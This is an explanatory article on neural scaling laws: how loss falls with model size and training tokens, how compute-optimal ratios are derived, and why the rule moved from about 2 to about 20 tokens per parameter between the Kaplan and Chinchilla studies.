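# Trading model size against training data: rules of thumb from scaling curves, and where they fail

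## What do scaling curves show, and what is being exchanged?

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size and the amount of data it has learned from. Researchers obtain one by training many networks of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. They do this mainly because big training runs are too expensive to repeat. A developer can train dozens of small models and extend the curve to predict how well a much larger model should perform. The curves also give exchange rates between size and data. The best known is the rule of thumb that a language model should train on about 20 pieces of text for each of its adjustable numbers. Developers use these rates to plan training runs, and forecasters use them to estimate when AI systems might reach a given level of ability.

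### Parameters, tokens and loss

A model's size, N, is the number of parameters in its network, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to raise the probability of the tokens that did come next. D is the number of tokens a model trains on, which is also the size of the dataset if training uses each token only once.

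Loss measures how far off the predictions are. Suppose a text reads "the ship left the harbour" and the model, after the first four words, gives "harbour" a probability of 0.5. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, which is 0.69, in units called nats. With a probability of 0.1 the loss would be 2.30, and with 0.9 it would be 0.11. The model's loss, L, also called cross-entropy, is the average over many tokens of text that the model did not train on. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of 10.8 nats. Loss also depends on how the developer cuts text into tokens, so losses under different vocabularies are not directly comparable.

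### A power law with a floor

As a model grows, its loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found that one simple form fitted this pattern for images, video and mathematics problems:

L = E + A / x^α

Here x can be parameters, tokens or compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large x gets. For text, it exists because even an ideal predictor could not know which of several plausible words a writer picked. The rest, A / x^α, is a power law, so every doubling of x shrinks it by the same factor, 2^−α. The exponent α therefore determines how fast returns diminish, and the coefficient A scales the whole term.

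For tiny images of 8 by 8 pixels, where a token is a colour value, Henighan and colleagues fitted a formula that amounts to L = 3.12 + 2.86 / N^0.24, where N is the number of parameters. A model with 1 million parameters then has a loss of about 3.22, and one with 100 million about 3.15. The total loss barely changes, but the part above the floor of 3.12 falls by a factor of three, from 0.104 to 0.034, and each tenfold increase in parameters cuts it by the same proportion. This is why researchers subtract the floor before plotting. Taking logarithms of what remains gives log(L − E) = log A − α log x, a straight line with slope −α and a height that depends on A. Without the subtraction, the line bends and flattens as the loss nears E.

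The floor, E, is itself an estimate, and for language a rather uncertain one. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that their models were approaching it and fitted pure power laws without it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put it at 1.69 nats per token for their text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the same formula to 240 of those training runs, reconstructed from a published figure, and got 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03. For a model with a loss of 2.0, further scaling could remove 0.31 on the first estimate and 0.18 on the second. Exponents from fits with and without a floor are not comparable, because the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues reported for model size describes how the whole loss shrinks (by about 5% per doubling), while the 0.35 of Besiroglu and colleagues describes only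 the part above E.

Much of this picture predates large language models. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu took subsets of datasets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, about doubling the size each time, and searched for the best model at each size. The work took roughly 50 years of processor time. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, where most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. They also expected this power law to fail at both extremes. With very little data a model does no better than guessing, and with enough data the error should settle at a floor, though none of their real applications had reached it.

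They also found that better architectures and training methods lowered the curve without changing its slope. In word prediction, two quite different kinds of network had almost the same exponent, 0.066. In character prediction, replacing one optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) with another lowered the curve by about 5%. Because the slope is so shallow, getting the same improvement from data alone would take about 1.7 times as much text.

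*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesizes that details of data and architecture change the coefficients but never the exponents, which would let exponents carry over from one setup to another. However, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) lists cases in which the exponent does depend on the setup, for instance on how researchers preprocessed the data. Fitted values alone are unlikely to settle the matter, because a small change in the data points can shift the exponent and coefficient together while barely moving the curve, as *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) points out. There is also no agreed explanation of why loss follows a power law, a gap that *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls fundamental. Without such an explanation, theory offers little guidance on how far the curve can be extrapolated.

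### Counting training compute

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan and colleagues gave the approximation that nearly everyone now uses. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter, or 2N. Training then needs a backward pass, a calculation of how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or 4N. Each token therefore costs about 6N operations, and a whole run costs

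C ≈ 6ND

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The 6ND shortcut works well for dense models, in which every token passes through all the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it differed from an itemised count by at most 10% across six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. However, it leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones in its context, which grows with the length of the context. Kaplan and colleagues put the ratio of omitted to included work at the context length divided by 12 times the model's internal width. At a width of 8,192, the omitted work is 2% of the included work for a context of 2,048 tokens, but about ten times the included work for a context of a million tokens. Li, Kudugunta and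 Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling papers, that 6ND may fail for long-context models for this reason.

Researchers can also choose which parameters to count in N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them. Hoffmann and colleagues included them. Li and colleagues found 15 papers that did not explain how they counted parameters or compute.

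### Three trade-offs under one name

Trading model size against data requires a formula that contains both. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) proposed the first such formula in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, with one power-law term for the model, one for the data, and a floor on the error. They described its coefficients as a form of "unit conversion" between model size, data size and error. They fitted it separately to six image datasets and three text datasets. On two of the larger ones, fits to models with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data predicted the full-scale error to within about 5%. Hoffmann and colleagues later used a formula with the same core terms for language models. Writers use "the trade-off between parameters and data" to mean several different things that can be read from such a formula.

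The most literal exchange is replacing parameters with data while keeping loss the same. Kaplan and colleagues observed that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens, so a smaller model can often match a larger one by training for longer, though the total compute usually changes. As the model shrinks, each parameter removed takes more data to replace, until no amount of data is enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that with model size held fixed, extra data reduces loss only down to a level that the model size determines. In the speech recognition experiments of Hestness and colleagues, a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours.

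With a fixed compute budget of 6ND, doubling the parameters (N) means halving the training tokens (D), which changes the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes on each of nine budgets and found that loss was always lowest at an intermediate size. Smaller models lacked capacity, and larger ones saw too little text. They trained Chinchilla to test their estimate of the best size. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, on a wide range of tasks while using about the same compute. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from Chinchilla's ratio. The rule estimates the best ratio but not how much more compute other ratios need to reach the same loss. Near the optimum the difference is small, as Kaplan and colleagues noted for somewhat larger or smaller models.

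How fast data must grow as models grow depends heavily on what the researchers wanted the data for. The table applies four published rules to a model that becomes eight times larger.

| What the rule is for | Source | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing each dataset with the model size that fits it best (word prediction) | Hestness and colleagues | about 20 times |
| Avoiding overfitting, where a model fits its training text better than new text | Kaplan and colleagues | about 5 times |
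| Lowest loss for a given compute budget | Kaplan and colleagues | about 2 times |
| Lowest loss for a given compute budget | Hoffmann and colleagues | 8 times |

Only the last two rows contradict each other. The others differ because they address different questions, which are easy to confuse. Li and colleagues, in a survey devoted to careful reporting, present Kaplan and colleagues' overfitting rule, under which data grow as N^0.74, as their rule for allocating compute. Kaplan and colleagues write that this rule "does not typically represent maximally compute-efficient training", and under their compute-efficient rule data grow only as about N^0.37.

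### One objective, one kind of data, one recipe

A fitted curve describes one training objective, one distribution of data and one way of training. Changing any of these may change the constants, sometimes by a lot.

The choice of metric alone can change the exponent. Hestness and colleagues scored the same image classifiers on the same images in three ways. The share of images for which the model's first guess was wrong fell with an exponent of 0.31, the share for which its first five guesses were all wrong fell with an exponent of 0.49, and the cross-entropy fell with an exponent of 0.35. The data can change the exponent too. When Henighan and colleagues raised the resolution of the same set of images from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 pixels, the exponent for model size dropped from 0.24 to 0.13, and the floor of the loss also moved. The exponent seems to vary less across kinds of written text. Kaplan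 and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages not used in training, and the loss fell with nearly the same exponent, at a roughly constant distance from the original curve. But they changed only the test text and kept the objective and recipe the same.

The recipe includes the optimizer, the batch size (how many tokens go into each adjustment) and the schedule for shrinking the adjustments. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) adds a term for batch size to the usual formula and uses data from about 3,000 runs, but acknowledges that it is unclear how well such laws generalise to other training setups or tasks. Scaling curves are also limited by the range of model sizes used to fit them. In most of the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, no model trained had more than 1 billion parameters, and they found no consensus on how far beyond the fitted runs a curve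 remains accurate.

Researchers at MIT and IBM collected 485 models from 40 families and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. According to MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, an error of about 4% in the predicted loss is the best one can expect, because training runs differ by chance. That may be precise enough for choosing between two training plans, but it is less adequate for estimating an exchange rate between model size and data, because the curves are so flat. On the curve for model size that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, a 4% difference in loss corresponds to a 1.7-fold difference in parameters.

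## How is an exchange rate derived from a fitted curve?

Once a scaling law has been fitted, its exchange rates follow from a few lines of calculus. The usual starting point is the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for language models:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Besides the irreducible loss E, the fitted curve has two power-law terms. A / N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text.

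### Replacing parameters at equal loss

Removing one parameter raises the loss by αA / N^(α+1), the slope of the size term. Adding one training token lowers it by βB / D^(β+1). The number of tokens needed to replace one parameter is the ratio of these two marginal gains:

tokens per parameter removed = (αA / N^(α+1)) / (βB / D^(β+1))

The rate is easier to use in percentages. Cutting N by 1% raises the loss by 1% of αA / N^α, and increasing D by 1% lowers it by 1% of βB / D^β. Keeping the loss unchanged after a 1% cut in parameters therefore requires (αA / N^α) / (βB / D^β) percent more tokens.

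The rate depends heavily on a model's initial parameter and token counts. With the constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) would need only 0.36% more tokens to make up for having 1% fewer parameters, or about 0.4 tokens per parameter removed. For Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens), the same cut requires 1.03% more tokens, or about 21 per parameter. These rates hold only for small changes.

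### The compute-optimal split

With training compute fixed at C = 6ND, removing 1% of the parameters frees enough compute for about 1% more tokens. If it takes less than 1% more tokens to make up for the lost parameters, the smaller model ends up with a lower loss. If it takes more than 1%, the developer should enlarge the model instead. Neither change helps when the two gains are equal:

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

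Replacing D with C / 6N and solving for N gives the results that Hoffmann and colleagues published:

N = G (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) (C/6)^b

where a = β / (α + β), b = α / (α + β) and G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The exponents a and b add up to 1 because N times D must grow in proportion to compute. The exponent for model size has the data exponent, β, in its numerator because, when β is large, a modest increase in data removes much of the data term, which leaves more of any extra compute for parameters.

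Dividing D by N gives the tokens-per-parameter ratio:

D / N = G^(−2) (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

The best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every compute budget only if α = β. It then equals (B/A)^(1/α), so a ratio of 20 with α = 0.35 would need B to be about 2.9 times A. If α is larger than β, the best ratio rises with compute, and if α is smaller, it falls. A fixed rule such as "20 tokens per parameter" therefore assumes that the two exponents are equal or nearly equal. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition for a formula in which N and D interact.

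At the optimum, the equal-loss rate equals D / N. If the best ratio is 20, replacing one parameter takes 20 tokens. This holds only at the optimum, as the figure of 0.4 for Gopher shows.

Putting the best N and D back into the formula gives the lowest loss available for each compute budget C. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the reducible loss, the part above E, is then proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the refitted constants, αβ/(α+β) is 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss.

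### One budget, three answers

For a budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what Chinchilla used, C/6 is 9.83 × 10²². Hoffmann and colleagues published A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, αA / (βB) is 1.20, G is 1.345 and G^(−2) is 0.553. The exponent on C/6 is 0.06 / 0.62, or 0.097, and raising C/6 to that power gives 168. Multiplying 0.553 by 168 gives 93 tokens per parameter.

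Besiroglu and colleagues obtained A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, G^(−2) is 69.9 and the exponent on C/6 is −0.025, which makes that factor 0.263. Multiplying the two gives 18 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's actual ratio.

| Constants | α | β | Best model size | Best number of tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 33 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
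| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded exponents | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The middle row differs from the first only in rounding. Besiroglu and colleagues found the more precise exponents in comments in the original paper's source file. A change of 0.0008 in α and 0.0049 in β moves the answer from 59 to 93. Such small changes matter because the exponents apply to very large numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that rounding β down to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

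Hoffmann and colleagues projected from this fit that the best model for Gopher's budget would have 40 billion parameters. The unrounded exponents reproduce that projection, but the rounded ones printed in the paper give a noticeably smaller model. Rounding the refitted exponents to 0.35 and 0.37 has less effect, moving the answer only from 18 to 16 tokens per parameter, because both exponents go up and the gap between them barely changes. The rest of the difference, from 59 down to 18, comes from the original fit, in which the optimizer stopped too early.

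### Choosing which models to train

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. In one, they trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each in four runs of different lengths, and tracked the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which model had reached the lowest loss. Plotting the size of these models against compute on logarithmic axes gives a line whose slope is a.

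Another estimate in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" came from runs at equal compute, with budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, the researchers fitted a parabola to final loss against the logarithm of model size and found its lowest point. They then fitted a power law to show how the model size at that point changed with compute. For the last estimate, they fitted the five constants of the full formula to all the final losses together.

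The three estimates of a were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. These small differences matter because the ratio D / N scales as C^(1−2a). If compute increases a thousandfold, the ratio stays the same when a is 0.50 but rises by a factor of 1.7 when a is 0.46.

The equal-compute method is popular because it needs only simple fits, but a parabola only approximates the loss curve. When α and β differ, the curve is steeper on one side, and the lowest point of the parabola misses the true optimum. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, using noise-free losses calculated from the formula. With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, and model sizes sampled from a sixteenth of the optimum to sixteen times the optimum, the method underestimated the best number of tokens at 10²⁴ FLOP by 5%. When one exponent was three times the other, it underestimated by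 23%. The error is the same factor at every budget, so it shifts the level of the line without changing a or b.

A narrower range of sizes reduces this error but increases the error from centering the range in the wrong place. Researchers have to choose the center before they know where the optimum is, and a narrow range that misses the optimum contains little information about it. If the center is off by different amounts at different budgets, the estimates of a and b are wrong too. Czech and colleagues saw signs of both problems in published curves from Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

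To fit the whole formula, researchers can instead train models on a grid that combines many values of N with many values of D. Videau and colleagues trained 134 combinations, with 15 model sizes from 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and 16 dataset sizes from 316 million to 316 billion tokens. Most of the compute in such a grid goes to the few largest models with the most data. They therefore tried an L-shaped design, which trains small models on many amounts of text and models of many sizes on little text, using about a fifth of the full grid's compute. With the standard formula, however, this raised the average error on much larger held-out runs from 5% to 15%. The L-shaped design worked well only with their own formula, in which N and D interact.

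Each run also has to be a fair measurement of what a model of that size can do. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many combinations of training settings they tried at each scale. They saw no law with four combinations, a clear but imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. How they counted parameters mattered much less. Small models were more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so careless tuning affects some points on the curve more than others and can bend it.

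### Fitting the constants and putting error bars on them

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the full formula by finding the five constants that brought the predicted logarithm of the loss closest to the measured one. Using logarithms makes a 1% error count the same whether the loss is high or low. They scored the errors with the Huber loss, which squares errors below a threshold, here about 0.1%, but counts larger errors only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs have less influence than under ordinary least squares. With a higher threshold, the formula followed the small runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly.

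The search can also get stuck far from the best fit, because standard optimizers move in small steps and stop when no small step improves the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran the optimizer from 4,500 starting combinations of constants and kept the best result. Czech and colleagues recommend searching only over the exponents α and β. For any given values of these, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so least squares yields those three directly.

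This makes the calculation more stable but adds no information beyond what the runs contain. Czech and colleagues found that changing A or B near the best fit hardly affects the quality of the fit, even with noise-free data. Besiroglu and colleagues used a bootstrap to measure the uncertainty in the constants. They refitted the formula 4,000 times, each time to 240 runs drawn at random from their original 240, with repeats allowed. The standard errors were 0.02 for each exponent, 125 for A, and 1,293 for B, which is more than half the estimated value of B.

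These error bars are misleading when read one at a time. Raising B alone by one standard error would move the best ratio from 18 to 71, but a larger B generally comes with a larger β, and the two changes largely cancel over the range of the data. The estimate of a is 0.513 with a standard error of only 0.018, so equal exponents, which would make a exactly 0.5, are well within the error. Lourie and colleagues likewise found that forcing the exponents to be equal made little difference to their fits. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis under various perturbations and also concluded that its guidance on splitting compute is robust.

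The cancellation becomes less reliable further from the data. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with very few tokens for their model size. Including them raises B from 2,085 to 12,530, β to 0.452 and E to 1.89. Both sets of constants predict a loss of 2.63 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, but at 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP the second set implies a best ratio of about 6 tokens per parameter instead of 18. Besiroglu and colleagues give 25.6 for the second set, but the printed constants produce that value only near 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Even with the five runs excluded, their 80% interval for the best ratio at 10²⁶ FLOP is about 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

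A bootstrap finds the best fit for each resampled set of runs but does not look for other fits that are nearly as good. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for these in four published sets of runs. They took every fit they could find that matched the data at least as well as the one from the standard procedure, and extended each to 300 times the largest training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for the same loss. Better optimization would remove part of this spread, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. In an artificial dataset, though, two fits within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75. These are extreme cases with no probabilities attached, so they are not directly comparable to a confidence interval. They also concern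 the predicted loss, which can be badly wrong even when the predicted split between model size and data is about right.

### Why a wrong ratio can still cost little

Loss changes little near the optimum because the gain from more tokens there exactly offsets the harm from fewer parameters. The penalty for a wrong ratio grows with the square of the shift. If the chosen ratio is off by a factor r, the formula gives, for moderate errors,

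share of compute wasted ≈ (α + β) (ln r)² / 8

Here the wasted compute is what a developer could have saved by using the right ratio to reach the same loss. The constants E, A and B drop out, so the large uncertainty about B does not affect the penalty for a given error. With the refitted exponents, a ratio that is wrong by a factor of two wastes about 4% of the compute, and one that is wrong by a factor of four wastes about a sixth. A developer who followed the printed constants and trained with 93 tokens per parameter instead of 18 would waste about a fifth, and the loss would rise from 1.974 to 1.980.

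Czech and colleagues estimated this cost for Llama 3, using data points they extracted from a published figure. At a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the parabola method gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the formula. At fixed compute, the model is then too small by the same factor, so the ratio of tokens to parameters is too high by a factor of 1.6 squared, or about 2.6. They estimated the waste at 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The approximation above gives 7% to 8% if α + β is around 0.7.

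The same flatness makes the optimum hard to locate. At 10²¹ FLOP, a ratio off by a factor of four raises the loss by only about 0.015 nats. In the equal-compute experiments that Czech and colleagues examined, measured losses typically scattered around the fitted curve by 0.01 to 0.05. A handful of runs may therefore not be enough to distinguish a ratio of 20 from one of 80.

An error in the exchange rate matters little to someone who has a fixed compute budget and wants the lowest loss. But it can greatly change the estimates of a forecaster who starts from a model size and asks how much data and compute the model would need. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues' equal-compute method gives 26.5 trillion tokens, while their fit of the full formula gives 94.1 trillion. The corresponding estimates of training compute, both from the same paper, are 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 5.7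 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which differ by a factor of 3.6.

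## Why did the rule change from about 2 to about 20 tokens per parameter?

The figure of about 2 tokens per parameter describes what developers did between 2020 and 2022, and was never a published rule. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. Gopher had 1.1, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, had 0.5. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) note in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Under those laws, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as compute grows, but Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that it stays near 20. Both the Kaplan and Hoffmann teams trained transformers, the network design behind most language models, to predict the next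 token, and both used mostly web text. Their disagreement came mostly from how they ran the experiments and counted the results.

### Large models, stopped early

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so training a fairly large model and stopping early, at about 10% above its eventual loss, took the least compute. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of its eventual loss, this took 2.7 times the parameters but 65% less compute.

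The best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.73, so the amount of training data grew as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model has about 5.4 times the parameters but is trained on only 1.9 times the tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters falls by a factor of 2.9.

At the scale of Kaplan and colleagues' larger experiments, their rule gives nearly the same answer as the later one from Hoffmann and colleagues. For a run of about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the Kaplan constants give 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, or 15 tokens per parameter. The Hoffmann constants give about 1.1 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens, or about 21 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 used 2,000 times as much compute, and at that scale the two rules give very different answers.

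| Use of GPT-3's budget (3.15 × 10²³ FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of Kaplan and colleagues | 310 billion | 170 billion | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Rule of Hoffmann and colleagues | 50 billion | 1.1 trillion | 21 |

Kaplan and colleagues stated their rule for very small batches, which they expected to need half the compute of the batches they recommended in practice. The first row allows for this difference. GPT-3 was thus smaller than it would have been under the rule of its time. Kaplan and colleagues had remarked that researchers usually train smaller models for longer than is most efficient, because of hardware constraints.

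Their separate rule for avoiding overfitting came from runs that varied both model size (N) and dataset size in tokens (D), with each run stopped once the loss on unseen text no longer fell. The extra loss from limited data depended almost entirely on N^0.74 / D, where 0.74 is the fitted exponent for model size (0.076) divided by the one for data (0.103). To keep that extra loss within the random variation between runs, a model needs at least about 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens. That is 23 billion tokens for 1 billion parameters and about 1 trillion for GPT-3's 175 billion, more than three times what GPT-3 was trained on.

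Kaplan and colleagues saw that the two rules would eventually conflict. If model size grows as C^0.73, avoiding overfitting requires data to grow as C^0.54, which is twice the exponent in the compute-efficient rule. They estimated that the conflict would arise at roughly 1 trillion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. The corrected exponents remove the conflict. If model size grows only as C^0.5, avoiding overfitting requires data to grow as C^0.37, and compute-optimal data already grow faster than that.

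### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models had over 500 million parameters, while many of the earlier team's had fewer than 100 million. Their three estimates of the exponent for model size were all close to 0.5, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The method that tracks the lowest loss over whole training runs gives 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for one with 1 trillion.

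For Gopher's budget, the three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters, while the older rule would have given about 485 billion. The team chose 70 billion for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

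Some of this gain may not come from the ratio, because Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer and stored its parameters at higher precision during training. These changes alone clearly improved the loss in a trial with 680 million parameters. A smaller experiment isolates the ratio better. At 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of 2.80 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, and one of 4.74 billion, close to the older recommendation, with the same batch size, maximum learning rate and proportions. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

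The formula as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues predicts that these differences are about 0.01 nats in the small experiment and 0.026 nats between Gopher and Chinchilla. At such low losses, even a small improvement takes a lot of compute. By the same formula, a model with the best ratio would have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

The comparison is good evidence that 1 token per parameter is too few, but much weaker evidence for 20 in particular, because Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable runs at large scale. The refitted formula predicts that a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 2.45 trillion tokens, or 61 tokens per parameter, would have had a loss within 0.004 nats of Chinchilla's.

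### The error in the third method

The third method did imply a ratio of that order. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that this contradicted both the ratio the original team chose for Chinchilla and the results of the team's other two methods.

The reported precision was also implausible. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80% interval for the exponent of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times as wide using 240 of the original runs. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the reported one would have required about 600,000 runs.

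Both problems arose because the original team averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of summing them. Averaging made each remaining improvement look smaller, so the optimizer stopped before it reached the best fit. It also stopped early each time the team refitted the formula to resampled data, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and seemed far more certain than they were. A lead author of the original paper confirmed this. After Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit, the third method agreed with the other two, at around 20 tokens per parameter.

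### Learning-rate schedules

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the error in the older study, by Kaplan and colleagues, came from how it scheduled the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Researchers usually lower the learning rate over a run, and the loss drops as they do. Kaplan and colleagues planned this decline over 131 billion tokens for every model but read off losses long before the end, so those losses were higher than if the decline had been planned for a run of that length. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that planning a decline more than 25% longer than the run noticeably raises the loss, but they did not show that this changes the best split between parameters and data.

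Porian and colleagues tested this by repeating the older study in more than 900 runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, and correcting its faults one after another. Matching the learning rate's decline to the length of each run lowered the exponent for model size only from 0.60 to 0.57. In their final setup, the learning rate did not decline, and the exponent still fell to about 0.50. A declining rate did give lower losses, so Hoffmann and colleagues were right to recommend it, but it did not cause the difference between the two rules.

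Compute-optimal runs stop short of convergence in both the older and the newer study, so convergence cannot explain why their results differ. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is therefore wrong to attribute the older result to its use of early training dynamics instead of runs trained to convergence.

### Parameters missing from the count

A language model has an embedding, which turns tokens into numbers, and an output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each token. Kaplan and colleagues used the same parameters for both and left them out of N and C. Looking up a token's numbers takes almost no arithmetic, but the output layer does as much arithmetic per parameter as the rest of the network.

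The uncounted output layer holds about 5% of the parameters in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but nearly all of them in a very small one. For example, a model with 768 counted parameters could have a single layer with an internal width of 8. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, its output layer would have another 402,000.

Pearce and Song (2024) worked out the consequences in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. For models shaped like those of Hoffmann and colleagues, they found that

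total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embedding. Doubling N from 1 million to 2 million raises the total only from 5.7 million to 8.0 million, or 39%. In the analysis, though, it uses up twice as much compute per token and halves the number of tokens. Enlarging a small model therefore looks like poor value, and the best split seems to need far more tokens. At 1 billion parameters, doubling N raises the total by 97%, so the distortion is almost gone.

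With the refitted constants, their equations give a best ratio of about 1,500 tokens per counted parameter for a model with 1 million counted parameters, and 26 for one with 1 billion. When all parameters are counted, the ratios at those sizes are 32 and 23. Fitting a line to the distorted points therefore gives a best model size that grows much too fast and a best amount of data that grows much too slowly.

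Pearce and Song then simulated the older study. They used the Chinchilla formula to generate training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 to 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters, and estimated the exponent using Kaplan and colleagues' way of counting parameters. With the refitted constants, the estimate was 0.78, although the formula's own exponent is 0.51. With the original constants, it was 0.74 instead of 0.46. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when all parameters were counted and 0.74 when the embedding was excluded. The models were tiny and had a context of only 16 tokens, but the results show that the counting method alone can produce most of the disagreement.

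### Warmup and batch size

Porian and colleagues found two more faults, both of which affected small models most. One was the length of warmup, the phase at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens, so it would finish training less than a tenth of the way through warmup. It had to train long past its best stopping point before the learning rate was high enough for it to perform well. Porian and colleagues instead set each model's warmup to one token per parameter.

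The batch size caused a similar problem. At 524,288 tokens per adjustment, the same small model would make only about 190 adjustments in its whole run. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate for each model size, along with a setting that controls how much the optimizer smooths over past batches. Small batches had performed poorly when that smoothing setting was not tuned.

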